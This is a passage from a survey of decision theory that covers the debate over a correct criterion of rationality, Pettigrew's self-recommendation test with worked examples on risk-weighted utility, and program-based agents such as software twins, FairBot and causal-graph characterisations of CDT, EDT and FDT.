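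Bensinger argued that such cases could arise for people too. If someone learned to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, it would be easy to put a causal decision theorist into a prisoner's dilemma with her own duplicate, and she would then do worse by following her theory. Christiano's diagnosis therefore fits an engineer whose design will influence what others predict, but not someone facing her duplicate. It also doesn't fit the programmer in the retro blackmail problem. The researcher has already predicted her design, so under R_CDT the programmer should build a machine that pays.

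Bensinger also said that MIRI had taken up decision theory mainly because the odd behaviour that CDT and EDT prescribe suggested to its researchers that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, including what makes them right. Choosing a theory to build into an AI was not, he said, the main aim. Garfinkel doubted that a true criterion would help with this misunderstanding. He argued that learning that hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, for instance, would give little insight into the computer science of decision-making.

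### Whether any criterion is correct

ESRogs asked why Garfinkel expected there to be a correct criterion at all. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and most people conclude that there is no perfect voting system. If no criterion satisfies both principles, perhaps there is no perfect criterion either. Once both sides agree that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy, it is unclear what is left to argue about.

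Garfinkel thought that when beliefs about something conflict, it is often more natural to give up one of them than to doubt that the thing exists. Suppose a man believes that a politician is incompetent and is also successfully carrying out an elaborate evil plan. When he notices the tension, he will probably stop believing that the politician is incompetent, not that the politician exists. ESRogs replied that nobody doubts the politician exists, but there is no comparable evidence for a single correct criterion. ESRogs suggested that the idea of what one should do might be a jumble of fifteen overlapping ideas that usually agree but sometimes conflict.

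Garfinkel treated this idea as one that can't be defined in simpler terms, perhaps like truth or existence. But he allowed that there might be no correct criterion. In that case, he said, academic decision theorists would be debating a question that has no real answer, and AI researchers would have even less reason to read their work.

Bensinger asked what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. Two alien species that disagree about whether carbon atoms have six protons can examine carbon, and if they disagree about whether pawns can move backwards in chess, they can consult the rules. Human brains did not evolve a detector for what is rational in itself, so he looked for an explanation in things like what people value and what helps them get it. Such an explanation fits well with judging theories by their success, but Garfinkel would not accept that it captures what he means by "rational".

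Someone who gives up on a correct criterion still has to act when she sees the two boxes, and another commenter in the thread suggested that she might be choosing between her earlier and later values. On the updateless view, a person who has not yet looked cares about both the case where she finds the bomb and the case where she finds the money. Once she sees the bomb, she stops caring about the other case, so the observation has changed her values as well as her beliefs. By her earlier values she should open the box, but by her later ones she should walk away. The commenter admitted that it is not clear which she should follow, since people's values do change in this way, and thought this made the argument for UDT less decisive.

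## Self-recommendation as a test of decision theories, 2022 to 2025

Garfinkel treated self-effacement as weak evidence against a theory of rational choice, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a closely related fault refutes a theory outright. He proposed a test for this fault in a 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*, and developed it in a draft paper, *On choosing how to choose* (2023). Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek published a revised version, *Choosing How to Choose*, in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 2025. Skyrms had already pointed out that choosing a decision method is itself a decision, and Meacham had used this idea to examine causal and evidential decision theory. Pettigrew mainly examined rivals of expected utility theory that treat risk, or uncertainty about probabilities, differently.

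### Applying a theory to itself

Disputes between decision theories often end in a clash of intuitions. Pettigrew wanted to avoid this by asking how well each theory serves people's ends. A common way to do this is to find cases in which a theory's followers are certain to end up with less than they could have had. Maximin, for example, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She then chooses between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain. Following Maximin, she takes the certain unit both times and ends up with 2, although the two bets together would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

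Pettigrew thinks this proves little, because Maximin might make up for the loss in other decision problems. To find out, we have to weigh good results in some problems against bad results in others, which is what decision theories are for. Weighing them by expected utility would beg the question against rival theories. Pettigrew therefore uses each theory to weigh its own results.

In his set-up, an agent chooses among decision theories before she knows which decision problem she will face. She has probabilities for the possible problems and for the states of the world that determine how each act turns out. A theory's utility in a given problem and state is the utility of the act that someone using the theory would pick there. A theory is self-recommending if, when applied to this choice, it permits choosing itself, and self-undermining if it doesn't.

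A bad theory can pass the test, since a theory that permits every act also permits itself. Maximin also passes if the agent might face a problem in which every option could yield the lowest possible utility, because all theories then have the same worst result. Pettigrew therefore uses the test only to eliminate theories.

His direct argument for eliminating those that fail is as follows:

1. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that are rationally impermissible.
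2. The theory forbids using it.
3. So using it is impermissible.
4. But it can't be impermissible to use the correct theory.
5. So the theory isn't correct.

Pettigrew allows one exception to the fourth step. If a theory is so complex that an agent can't work out what it permits, it may well be irrational for her to use it. Pettigrew and colleagues add exceptions for theories that take substantial resources to use or that people are likely to misapply. None of these exceptions helps a theory that fails the test, because the test assumes that using a theory takes no resources and always leads the agent to an act the theory permits.

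### Why expected utility theory passes

In an example of the test from the blog post, an agent will face one of two problems, each with a probability of 50%. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and which problem she faces gives no evidence about the state.

| | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1:** act A1 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
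| **Problem 1:** act B1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Problem 2:** act A2 | 4 | 19 | 11.5 | 7.75 |
| **Problem 2:** act B2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |

An expected utility maximizer picks B1 in Problem 1 and A2 in Problem 2. Before she knows which problem she will face, this plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 11.5 = 8.25, the highest of the four possible plans.

In each problem, an expected utility maximizer picks an act with at least as much expected utility as the act a follower of any rival theory picks. The expected utility of using a theory is the sum of the expected utilities of the acts picked in all the problems the agent might face, each weighted by the probability of the problem. Every term in the maximizer's sum is at least as large as the corresponding term in the rival's, so the total is too. Pettigrew proved this for Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the agent's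 acts have no bearing on the state of the world. The 2025 article adds that any plan with some chance of picking a worse act has a strictly lower total.

### A failure with numbers

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. An act's value is its worst possible utility plus each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. She then values A1 at 3 + 0.5² × (6 − 3) = 3.75 and B1 at 2 + 0.5² × (8 − 2) = 3.5, so she picks A1. By the same method, she picks A2 over B2.

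Now suppose she has to choose a plan in advance. A plan has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 25%. Picking A1 and A2 gives 3, 4, 6 or 19, which she values at

3 + 0.75² × 1 + 0.5² × 2 + 0.25² × 13 = 4.875.

Picking B1 and B2 gives 2, 7, 8 or 9, which she values at

2 + 0.75² × 5 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 1 = 5.125.

Her theory therefore requires her to choose A1 or A2, depending on the problem she faces, but ranks a plan of doing the opposite higher. The reversal comes largely from the 19. In Problem 2 its probability is 50%, and the improvement leading to it counts at a quarter of its size. In the plan its probability halves to 25%, but the weight on the improvement falls to a sixteenth. Unlike expected utilities, risk-weighted utilities can't simply be averaged across problems.

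The theory doesn't favour expected utility maximization either. The maximizer's plan, B1 and A2, has a risk-weighted utility of 4.8125, the lowest of the four. Pettigrew found a similar pattern when the agent might face any problem with two acts and two states. By her own standard, someone who squares probabilities does better with a somewhat less cautious version of the theory, but not with expected utility theory. He tried many other ways of weighting risk and found the same fault, but he hasn't proved that every one has it.

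The 2025 article makes a more general argument, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination of preferences, and theories like Buchak's are meant to allow it.

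Suppose an investor with these preferences has an 11% chance of being offered two stocks. Safe pays £1 million, and Risky pays £5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If she will get £1 million anyway without an offer, planning to buy Safe guarantees her £1 million, while planning to buy Risky gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She prefers to plan on Safe. If she will get nothing without an offer, planning on Safe gives her an 11% chance of £1 million and planning on Risky gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, and she prefers to plan on Risky. But once she has the offer, what she would otherwise have received no longer matters, so her theory ranks the stocks the same way in both cases. If it ranks one stock above the other, it conflicts with her preferred plan in one of the cases. If it ranks them equally, adding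 £1 to Risky creates the conflict, on the usual assumption that any small bonus breaks a tie.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Some philosophers represent an uncertain agent by a set of probability functions instead of one. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew examined six rules for such agents and found that only one was self-recommending in general. That rule tells the agent to act on the midpoint of her range of probabilities, so she behaves as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The 2025 article is more favorable to two of the most popular rules, E-Admissibility and Maximality. Pettigrew and colleagues write that popular rules of this sort "never straightforwardly undermine themselves".

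An example shows the difference. Suppose an agent's set has two members, one giving a claim X a probability of 40% and the other 60%. She will face one of two choices, with even odds. The first is between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £20 if X is false. The second is the same, except that the bet pays if X is true. Pounds stand for utility.

E-Admissibility permits an act if at least one probability function in the set gives it the highest expected utility. The bet against X is worth £12 by the 40% function and £8 by the 60% function, and the values are reversed for the bet on X. So in each choice she may either bet or take the £10.

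In the draft, Pettigrew assumed that an agent has some probability of picking each permitted act. By every function in the sets he tried, she would do better to follow the midpoint rule. The article instead begins with strategies that specify one act for each problem, and the test is whether a rule forbids every strategy that uses only acts the rule permits. E-Admissibility doesn't forbid them all. An agent who always goes by the 40% function will bet against X and decline to bet on it. By that function, her strategy is worth 0.5 × £12 + 0.5 × £10 = £11, and no other strategy is worth more, so E-Admissibility permits it.

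E-Admissibility forbids some strategies even when it permits each of their choices taken singly. Taking the £10 in both choices is worth £10 by either probability function, but each function values its own best strategy at £11. Tossing a coin in each choice is also worth £10, so E-Admissibility forbids that too. The agent has to settle on one function and maximize expected utility by it in both choices, even though she will face only one of them. Pettigrew and colleagues concede that one might doubt the value of coordinating with a choice that never happens. They also wonder how far their view differs from the view that people may adopt any of several precise probabilities.

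Maximality forbids an act only if a single alternative is better by every function in the set. It therefore permits taking the £10 in both choices, since any strategy that is better by one function is worse by the other. But if the agent has precise probabilities over a wide enough range of problems, Maximality also permits only the strategies of expected utility maximizers.

The two papers differ mostly about what counts as using one of these rules. On the article's account, E-Admissibility still forbids picking at random among permitted acts, and the draft had assumed that people do something close to such picking.

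Another rule, Γ-Maximin, remains self-undermining. It requires the option whose lowest expected utility, over all the functions in the set, is highest. Suppose one ball will be drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In one problem, the agent chooses between two bets. The first pays £10 if the ball is red, and the second pays £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. By Γ-Maximin she takes the first, since there may be no black balls. In the other problem, the first bet pays £10 if the ball is black or yellow, and the second pays £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise. Again she takes the first. If she is equally likely to face either problem, this strategy averages £5 whatever colour is drawn, while taking the second bet in both problems averages £6. So when she applies Γ-Maximin to the choice between strategies, it forbids the only strategy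 that follows Γ-Maximin in both problems.

### The assumption that Newcomb's problem breaks

The proof that expected utility theory passes assumes that the probability of facing each problem is the same whichever theory the agent uses. The 2025 article relaxes a related assumption by letting the problem she faces be evidence about the state of the world, but it still requires that her choice of theory make no difference to the problems or to what her options are worth.

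In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent's decision procedure affects which problem it is likely to face. Facing a full large box and facing an empty one are different problems, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each. Always taking both would therefore be better than leaving the $1,000 only when the large box is full, if the probability of a full box were the same for both procedures. But that probability is 1% for an agent who always takes both and 99% for one who leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full, so the second agent can expect to win far more, even though the first picks the better act in each problem.

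Pettigrew noted in 2023 that his proof doesn't cover causal or evidential decision theory. Pettigrew and colleagues go further and excuse the causal decision theorist who pays for a pill that will make her take one box. They say the pill "causes you to face a better decision problem down the line", whereas the investor's plan to buy a stock has no such effect. Their objection therefore applies only when choosing a strategy has no causal or evidential bearing on later decision problems, so the test doesn't count against causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem.

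### Fullhart's defence of self-defeat

Even within these limits, one can ask why a theory shouldn't rank a plan differently from the acts that make it up. Fullhart defends theories that are directly self-defeating in Parfit's sense, and much of his defence also applies to theories that rank plans and acts differently.

In one of his cases, a Russian nobleman is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age, donating best serves the aims he has then, whatever he does at the other age. But if he donates both times, the gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer to have made neither.

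Fullhart distinguishes two ways of assessing such choices. One can assess a single choice while taking the others as given (the Act Perspective) or compare whole combinations of choices (the Pattern Perspective). Under the theory that people should serve their present aims, the nobleman should donate at 20 and should donate at 60, but donating both times is worse than not donating at all. Fullhart argues that these verdicts are consistent because they concern different sets of options.

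Fullhart also argues that the theory can still guide action, since only the Act Perspective tells an agent what to do. In one example, 100,000 people live under a dictatorship and wear bracelets that let the government shock them. The bracelets stop working. The best combination is for everyone to take them off, because they could then overthrow the government, but anyone who takes hers off while others don't will be tortured and killed. Each citizen knows that somebody will lose their nerve, so she should keep hers on. Fullhart thinks the Pattern Perspective gives bad advice here because it ignores this knowledge.

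Patterns of action still matter for criticism. Fullhart discusses a professor who could easily review a student's paper but knows that he would watch James Bond films instead. He ought to decline the request so that the student can ask someone more reliable. She can still blame him, because he could have accepted and done the work.

The agent with the two problems is in a milder position than the nobleman. She will face only one of her problems, and in it she will get the act that her theory ranks higher. Fullhart's reply to the charge of inconsistency also applies to her, since choosing A2 over B2 is a different choice from choosing one plan over another. His reply about guidance is less convincing in her case. The citizen's extra information changes the likely results of taking off the bracelet. When the risk-weighted agent learns that she faces Problem 2, she learns nothing about which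 state the world is in, and an expected utility maximizer would stick to her plan. She does learn that the outcomes of Problem 1 are no longer possible, but this matters only if it is rational to let an outcome's weight depend on how it ranks among the others.

### Whether the distinction answers Pettigrew

Bales's reply to critics of utilitarianism doesn't help here, just as it didn't help in the Satan's apple case. Someone who has never heard of Buchak and picks A1 or A2 out of habit is still following a plan that Buchak's theory ranks below the opposite one. Fullhart likewise regards direct self-defeat as a problem within a theory's standard of rightness. A defender of Buchak could say that her theory covers only acts, not plans. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that such theories are supposed to apply to any list of utilities and probabilities, and that a choice between plans has the same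 form as a choice between ordinary gambles.

On a broader form of the distinction, using a correct theory is itself an option that the theory assesses, and Parfit thought that the theory could advise against it. If so, the premise that using the correct theory can't be impermissible is false, and the case of a causal decision theorist offered the pill is a clear counterexample. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that example and so have in effect narrowed the premise. They need to claim only that using the correct theory can't be impermissible when using it is free and accurate and makes no difference except through the acts it leads to.

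The narrower premise is harder to reject. The pill gives the causal decision theorist a much better chance of a full box. Buchak's agent would also give up utility to commit herself, but doing so would change only her own picks. She would give up as much as 0.25 units of utility to commit to B1 and B2 before she knows which problem she will face, and as much as 0.25 to be released once she knows. If she gave up 0.2 each time, she would end up with the act she would have picked anyway and 0.4 less utility. She can avoid this by foreseeing the second trade and declining the first, but then she is left with a plan that her own theory ranks third out of four.

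She can still reject the narrower premise. Pettigrew and colleagues show that a theory undermines itself, for some probabilities of facing different problems, whenever it violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a lottery that might yield the better option is better than the same lottery with the worse option in its place. People who think Allais's preferences are rational already reject Independence, because those preferences violate it. They are unlikely to accept a premise that would commit them to it, so the test may end in the same clash of intuitions that Pettigrew hoped to avoid.

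## Agents that are identical to their algorithms, 2016 to 2026

The test of self-recommendation treats picking a theory and picking an act as separate choices. A computer program doesn't seem to have separate choices of this kind. If an agent simply is a running program, its act is whatever the program outputs, and it could not act otherwise without being a different program. Judging the act and judging the program then look like a single task. One can set the argument out in steps:

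1. A deterministic agent is a running program, so its act is the program's output for the inputs it receives.
2. So nothing could run that program on those inputs and perform a different act.
3. So no agent could have the best program and also perform an act that the best program doesn't output.
4. So the right act is the one that the best program outputs.

The first three steps are hard to deny for software, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The employee who told her boss the truth could not have had a firm rule against lying and also lied that afternoon, yet act-consequentialists still say she ought to have lied. The argument needs a further premise about what to hold fixed when comparing acts. A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including what other copies of the program do. A defender of the argument says a different act would have been a different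 output of the program, so every other copy would have acted differently too.

### Twins made of software

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a case that makes the defender's premise attractive. A deterministic AI system cares only about its own money. The authorities make a perfect copy, place it far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1 million to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Taking the $1,000 leaves a system $1,000 richer whatever its copy does, so according to CDT it should take the $1,000. But as a matter of logic the two systems will make the same choice, so either both get $1 million or both get $1,000, and neither can get $1,001,000 by exploiting the other.

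Carlsmith points out that a system can put words on its copy's whiteboard just by writing them on its own, and that no offer of money would enable it to make the whiteboards differ. He also objects to the numbers that a causal decision theorist uses. If the system is 99% sure that its copy will defect, the theorist values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But a system that cooperates is certain to get $1 million, so it shouldn't expect $10,000.

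Two-boxers can't reply that somebody is rewarding irrationality, because nobody is predicting or rewarding anything. Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating is just as good after the copying, when causal decision theorists see no point in committing to it. He does not regard cooperating as an irrational act that the system would have been wise to commit to.

A causal decision theorist can agree that only two outcomes will ever occur and still say that when both systems cooperate, each passes up $1,000. If a hardware fault made one of them press the wrong button, that system would end up with $1,001,000. So the causal comparison describes something that could happen, though the program could not choose it.

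Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating still holds if the two systems differ slightly, for example if one has a red hat and the other a blue one. Logic then no longer guarantees that they act alike, so the case rests on evidence. As in Newcomb's problem, a chance barely above 50% that they act alike is enough.

### Programs that read each other's code

A program's behaviour can also depend on that of a program that isn't its copy. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz had already considered a program, which Critch calls IsMeBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of IsMeBot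 get 2 each, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

Critch's FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both to run out of time and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. In fact both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. His proof adapts Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to proofs of limited length. It goes roughly as follows:

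1. Take a sentence S that states, "If S has a short proof, both FairBots cooperate."
2. Suppose that S has a short proof. Then there is also a fairly short proof that S has a short proof. Combining the two gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. Each FairBot would find that combined proof and cooperate. So if S has a short proof, both FairBots cooperate.
4. This is exactly what S states, so the reasoning so far proves S. That proof is short compared with the limit, so both FairBots do cooperate.

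The result also holds for programs with different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof. If the proof system never proves a falsehood, no program can get a payoff of 3 by exploiting FairBot.

Critch imagines that the two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout influences the other, so on a purely causal view each FairBot would do better to print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. He replies that this outcome is "logically incoherent". Carlsmith's system can't exploit its copy because they are the same program, whereas no opponent can exploit FairBot.

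A FairBot's cooperative code does cause it to benefit, because its opponent reads the code before deciding. A causal decision theorist who had to enter a program against FairBot would therefore enter another FairBot, which earns 2, rather than a program that always defects, which earns 1. She disagrees with Critch only about the moment when the program prints its move.

### Separating the decision from the rule

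A causal graph represents variables as nodes and influences as arrows. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a second node for each variable, which stands for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule R, or policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to the decision and also, by way of the predictor's method, to the contents of the opaque box. The three main theories then differ in what they do with these nodes:

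EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs = x)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs = x)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

Here U is utility, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" sets a node to a chosen value. Setting the decision cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, as the hardware fault does. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the result by randomly assigning acts to agents similar to oneself, in a way the predictor could not foresee, and recording what those agents get. So it makes sense to ask which act has the best effects even when the agent is a program.

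FDT combines two departures from CDT, which the graphs allow one to make separately. An FDT agent ignores her observations when she evaluates a rule, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless. She also uses a logical notion of causation, on which changing her rule changes it wherever anything runs it. Their six theories give these answers:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
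|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT that uses observations** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Followers of updateless CDT evaluate rules instead of acts, as the collapse argument seems to require, but they still defect against a twin who runs the same code. This happens because "the program" can mean either the copy installed in one machine or the code from which both machines got their copies. Changing the installed copy affects only that machine, but the collapse argument depends on changing what the code does wherever it runs, which affects the twin as well.

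### An agent that may be a simulation

A causal decision theorist can accept that an agent is a program and still evaluate single acts, if the agent is unsure which running copy it is. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from this idea. A simulation that takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million, while the real agent only loses $1,000 by doing so. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 50% and cares only about the real agent's money, one-boxing is ahead by

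0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it. On this account the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which copy it is. An FDT agent takes herself to be determining both.

The case is harder if the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Suppose she tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Judged in advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues use generalised thirding, by which the agent divides its belief among its possible positions in proportion to the expected number of copies in each. There is one copy after heads and two after tails, so the agent assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so its expected advantage is 1/3 × $1,000,000 −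 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the expected number of copies, 1.5, gives $499,000, which equals the advantage judged in advance.

This agreement arises because, with these beliefs, the causal advantage of an act is proportional to the gain, judged in advance, from making that act slightly more probable. A policy that is best in advance can't be improved in this way, so a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Cooper and colleagues prove that this also holds when nobody runs a simulation, provided that the behaviour of the predictor or twin varies smoothly with the agent's policy and the agent forms beliefs as if the predictor or twin were simulating it.

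The theorem shows that a CDT agent can stick to the best policy, not that it will choose it. In one example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who has to cooperate on two occasions and who is more likely to cooperate the more likely the agent is to do so. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, worth 2.19 in the game's payoffs. A CDT agent can stick to this policy, but it can equally stick to always defecting, worth 2.08, or to cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy, worth 1.68.

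Such beliefs also have a limit. A predictor's behaviour may jump, rather than vary smoothly, when the agent's probability of one-boxing crosses some threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that, once such jumps are possible, there is a problem in which no reasonable beliefs about one's position make the best policy acceptable to a CDT agent. Roughly, an agent's beliefs are reasonable if it takes seriously that it may be any exact copy that might exist and doesn't believe in copies that can't exist.

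Carlsmith had earlier objected to this defense of CDT. A simulation that cares only about itself, and that the predictor will switch off after it chooses, gains nothing by putting money in a box. Only the real agent's extra $1,000 is then at stake, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The software twins also care only about their own money, so being unsure which twin it is gives neither a reason to cooperate.

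### When do two systems run the same program?

The collapse argument assumes there is a fact about which other systems run the agent's program. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there may be no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad, which nothing inside the machines determines. If it has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

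The same would be true of an agent and the predictor's simulation of her, so whether FDT recommends one box would depend on how someone interprets the simulation's symbols. If the interpretation were loose enough, some process in the US economy could also match the agent's algorithm, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

The objection is weakest against Carlsmith's case, where the authorities copied the code and anyone who reads both machines by the same convention will find the same program in them. It matters more when the predictor works differently from the agent. MacAskill suggested that Scots might tend to take one box and the English to take both, so a predictor could do better than chance knowing only where people come from. Such a predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes. Demski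 thought that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing had never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

MacAskill also imagines a physical process that influences both people's choices and the contents of the box, and that becomes more like a predictor in a series of tiny steps. At some step FDT's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, though hardly anything has changed. An evidential decision theorist avoids this difficulty because she needs only a correlation, which can weaken gradually. FairBot avoids part of it too, since it searches for a proof of what the other program will do, whether or not the two programs are the same. But someone still has to decide which of the other program's outputs counts as cooperating.

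### Supposing that a program outputs something else

As Schwarz had objected, imagining that a deterministic program gives a different output for the same input means imagining a mathematical falsehood. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, and concludes that if a sum such as 6288 + 1048 came out differently, there would be no atoms and so nothing of value for an agent to choose.

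MacDermott and colleagues are more sympathetic to FDT but admit it has what they call an epistemic problem. An experimenter can measure the effects of an act by assigning acts at random, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to measure the effects of a logical change. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because an agent can estimate everything the theory requires by observing what happens to similar agents.

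An agent using EDT doesn't have to suppose anything false as long as she is unsure what she will do, because she can ask what each choice would be evidence of. But Demski points out that EDT runs into serious trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. If a program has proved that it will take both boxes, the probability that it takes one is 0, so the ordinary probability conditional on taking one is undefined.

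The collapse argument is therefore awkward for every theory. A program that cooperates cannot get the causal decision theorist's extra $1,000, but it also cannot do anything except cooperate. Any comparison of its options includes at least one that it will not output, and the theories disagree about how much else to imagine changing with that output.

### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), proposes keeping FDT's verdicts but giving up its claim that they are rational. A person commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If Parfit's stranded driver has made this commitment, he pays once he is home, even though he then thinks paying is irrational. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about "how, precisely, we should force our future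 selves to be irrational".

The commitment also covers Bomb, where the agent burns to death out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks people can make such commitments, just as telling oneself in the evening to get up early can have an effect the next morning. He allows that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep one if it meant dying. MacAskill and the writer Bentham's Bulldog regard Bomb as a decisive objection to FDT, and Schmied wants to offer people who find FDT's verdicts absurd something they can accept. He doesn't hold the view himself, and thinks FDT's defenders are much closer to the truth.

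Schmied claims that the two theories lead to the same choices in practice. But someone who makes the commitment by causal standards may end up following son-of-CDT, and would then still lose to anyone who predicted their behavior before they made the commitment. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail for this to matter. That is plausible for human beings but much less so for software, whose code others can copy and study, as the researcher does in the retro blackmail problem.

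The philosopher Kenny Easwaran responded by separating the questions in a similar way. He thinks that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which acts are rational and FDT about which decision algorithms are. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not output the rational act, and he compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. The comparison partly counts against him, since act and rule utilitarians disagree about which acts are right. Schmied made a similar point about FDT's defenders, who hold that the supposedly irrational act is the correct one. Yudkowsky also rejected Easwaran's description, saying that an FDT agent takes her algorithm as fixed and evaluates its possible outputs, rather than choosing among algorithms.

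On LessWrong, a commenter Schmied calls Wei, apparently Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought it more important to settle what the word means than to make FDT's recommendations acceptable, partly because he had little idea what those recommendations are. Until someone ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational, he didn't want to concede that they should make themselves irrational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Wei replied that this might win more agreement in the short run but cause more confusion later.

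The two facets also don't help an agent who has to choose between them, as the agent facing the bomb does. Carlsmith thinks too much interest in the word "rational" distracts people from the choice itself. In Newcomb's problem, he is content to say that two-boxing is rational in one sense and one-boxing in another. He finds this harder to accept for the software twins, because defecting there seems crazy to him.

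### The three questions for agents made of code

If an agent is a program, the right act is the best program's output only if we accept that acting differently would change the output wherever the program runs. On that premise, the software twins should cooperate. A causal decision theorist can reject the premise, because she can make sense of a change to one machine alone. Even people who accept it can disagree about the right act once the agent has seen what is in the boxes. Followers of the version of FDT that uses observations accept the premise, but they take both transparent boxes when they can see the million. So, given the premise, the right act matches the best program's output for identical twins with identical inputs, but not in general.

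Which program is best to have remains a separate question, because a program has features besides its outputs. Suppose a programmer adds a comment to IsMeBot without changing its output against any opponent. Both versions cooperate with IsMeBot, but IsMeBot cooperates only with its exact copy, so the original gets 2 and the new version gets 0. FDT's defenders would call this test unfair, but a programmer entering a program against IsMeBot must still account for the exact-copy requirement.

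Which program a limited machine can run also remains an open question. If a FairBot's limit is too low for it to complete any proofs, it defects against its own copy, and each gets 1 instead of 2. As with bounded optimality, the best program for a slow machine may choose a worse act than a faster machine would. Since the agent is the program, it could not have done better on that occasion, but its designer can still find out how much it would have earned with a higher limit.
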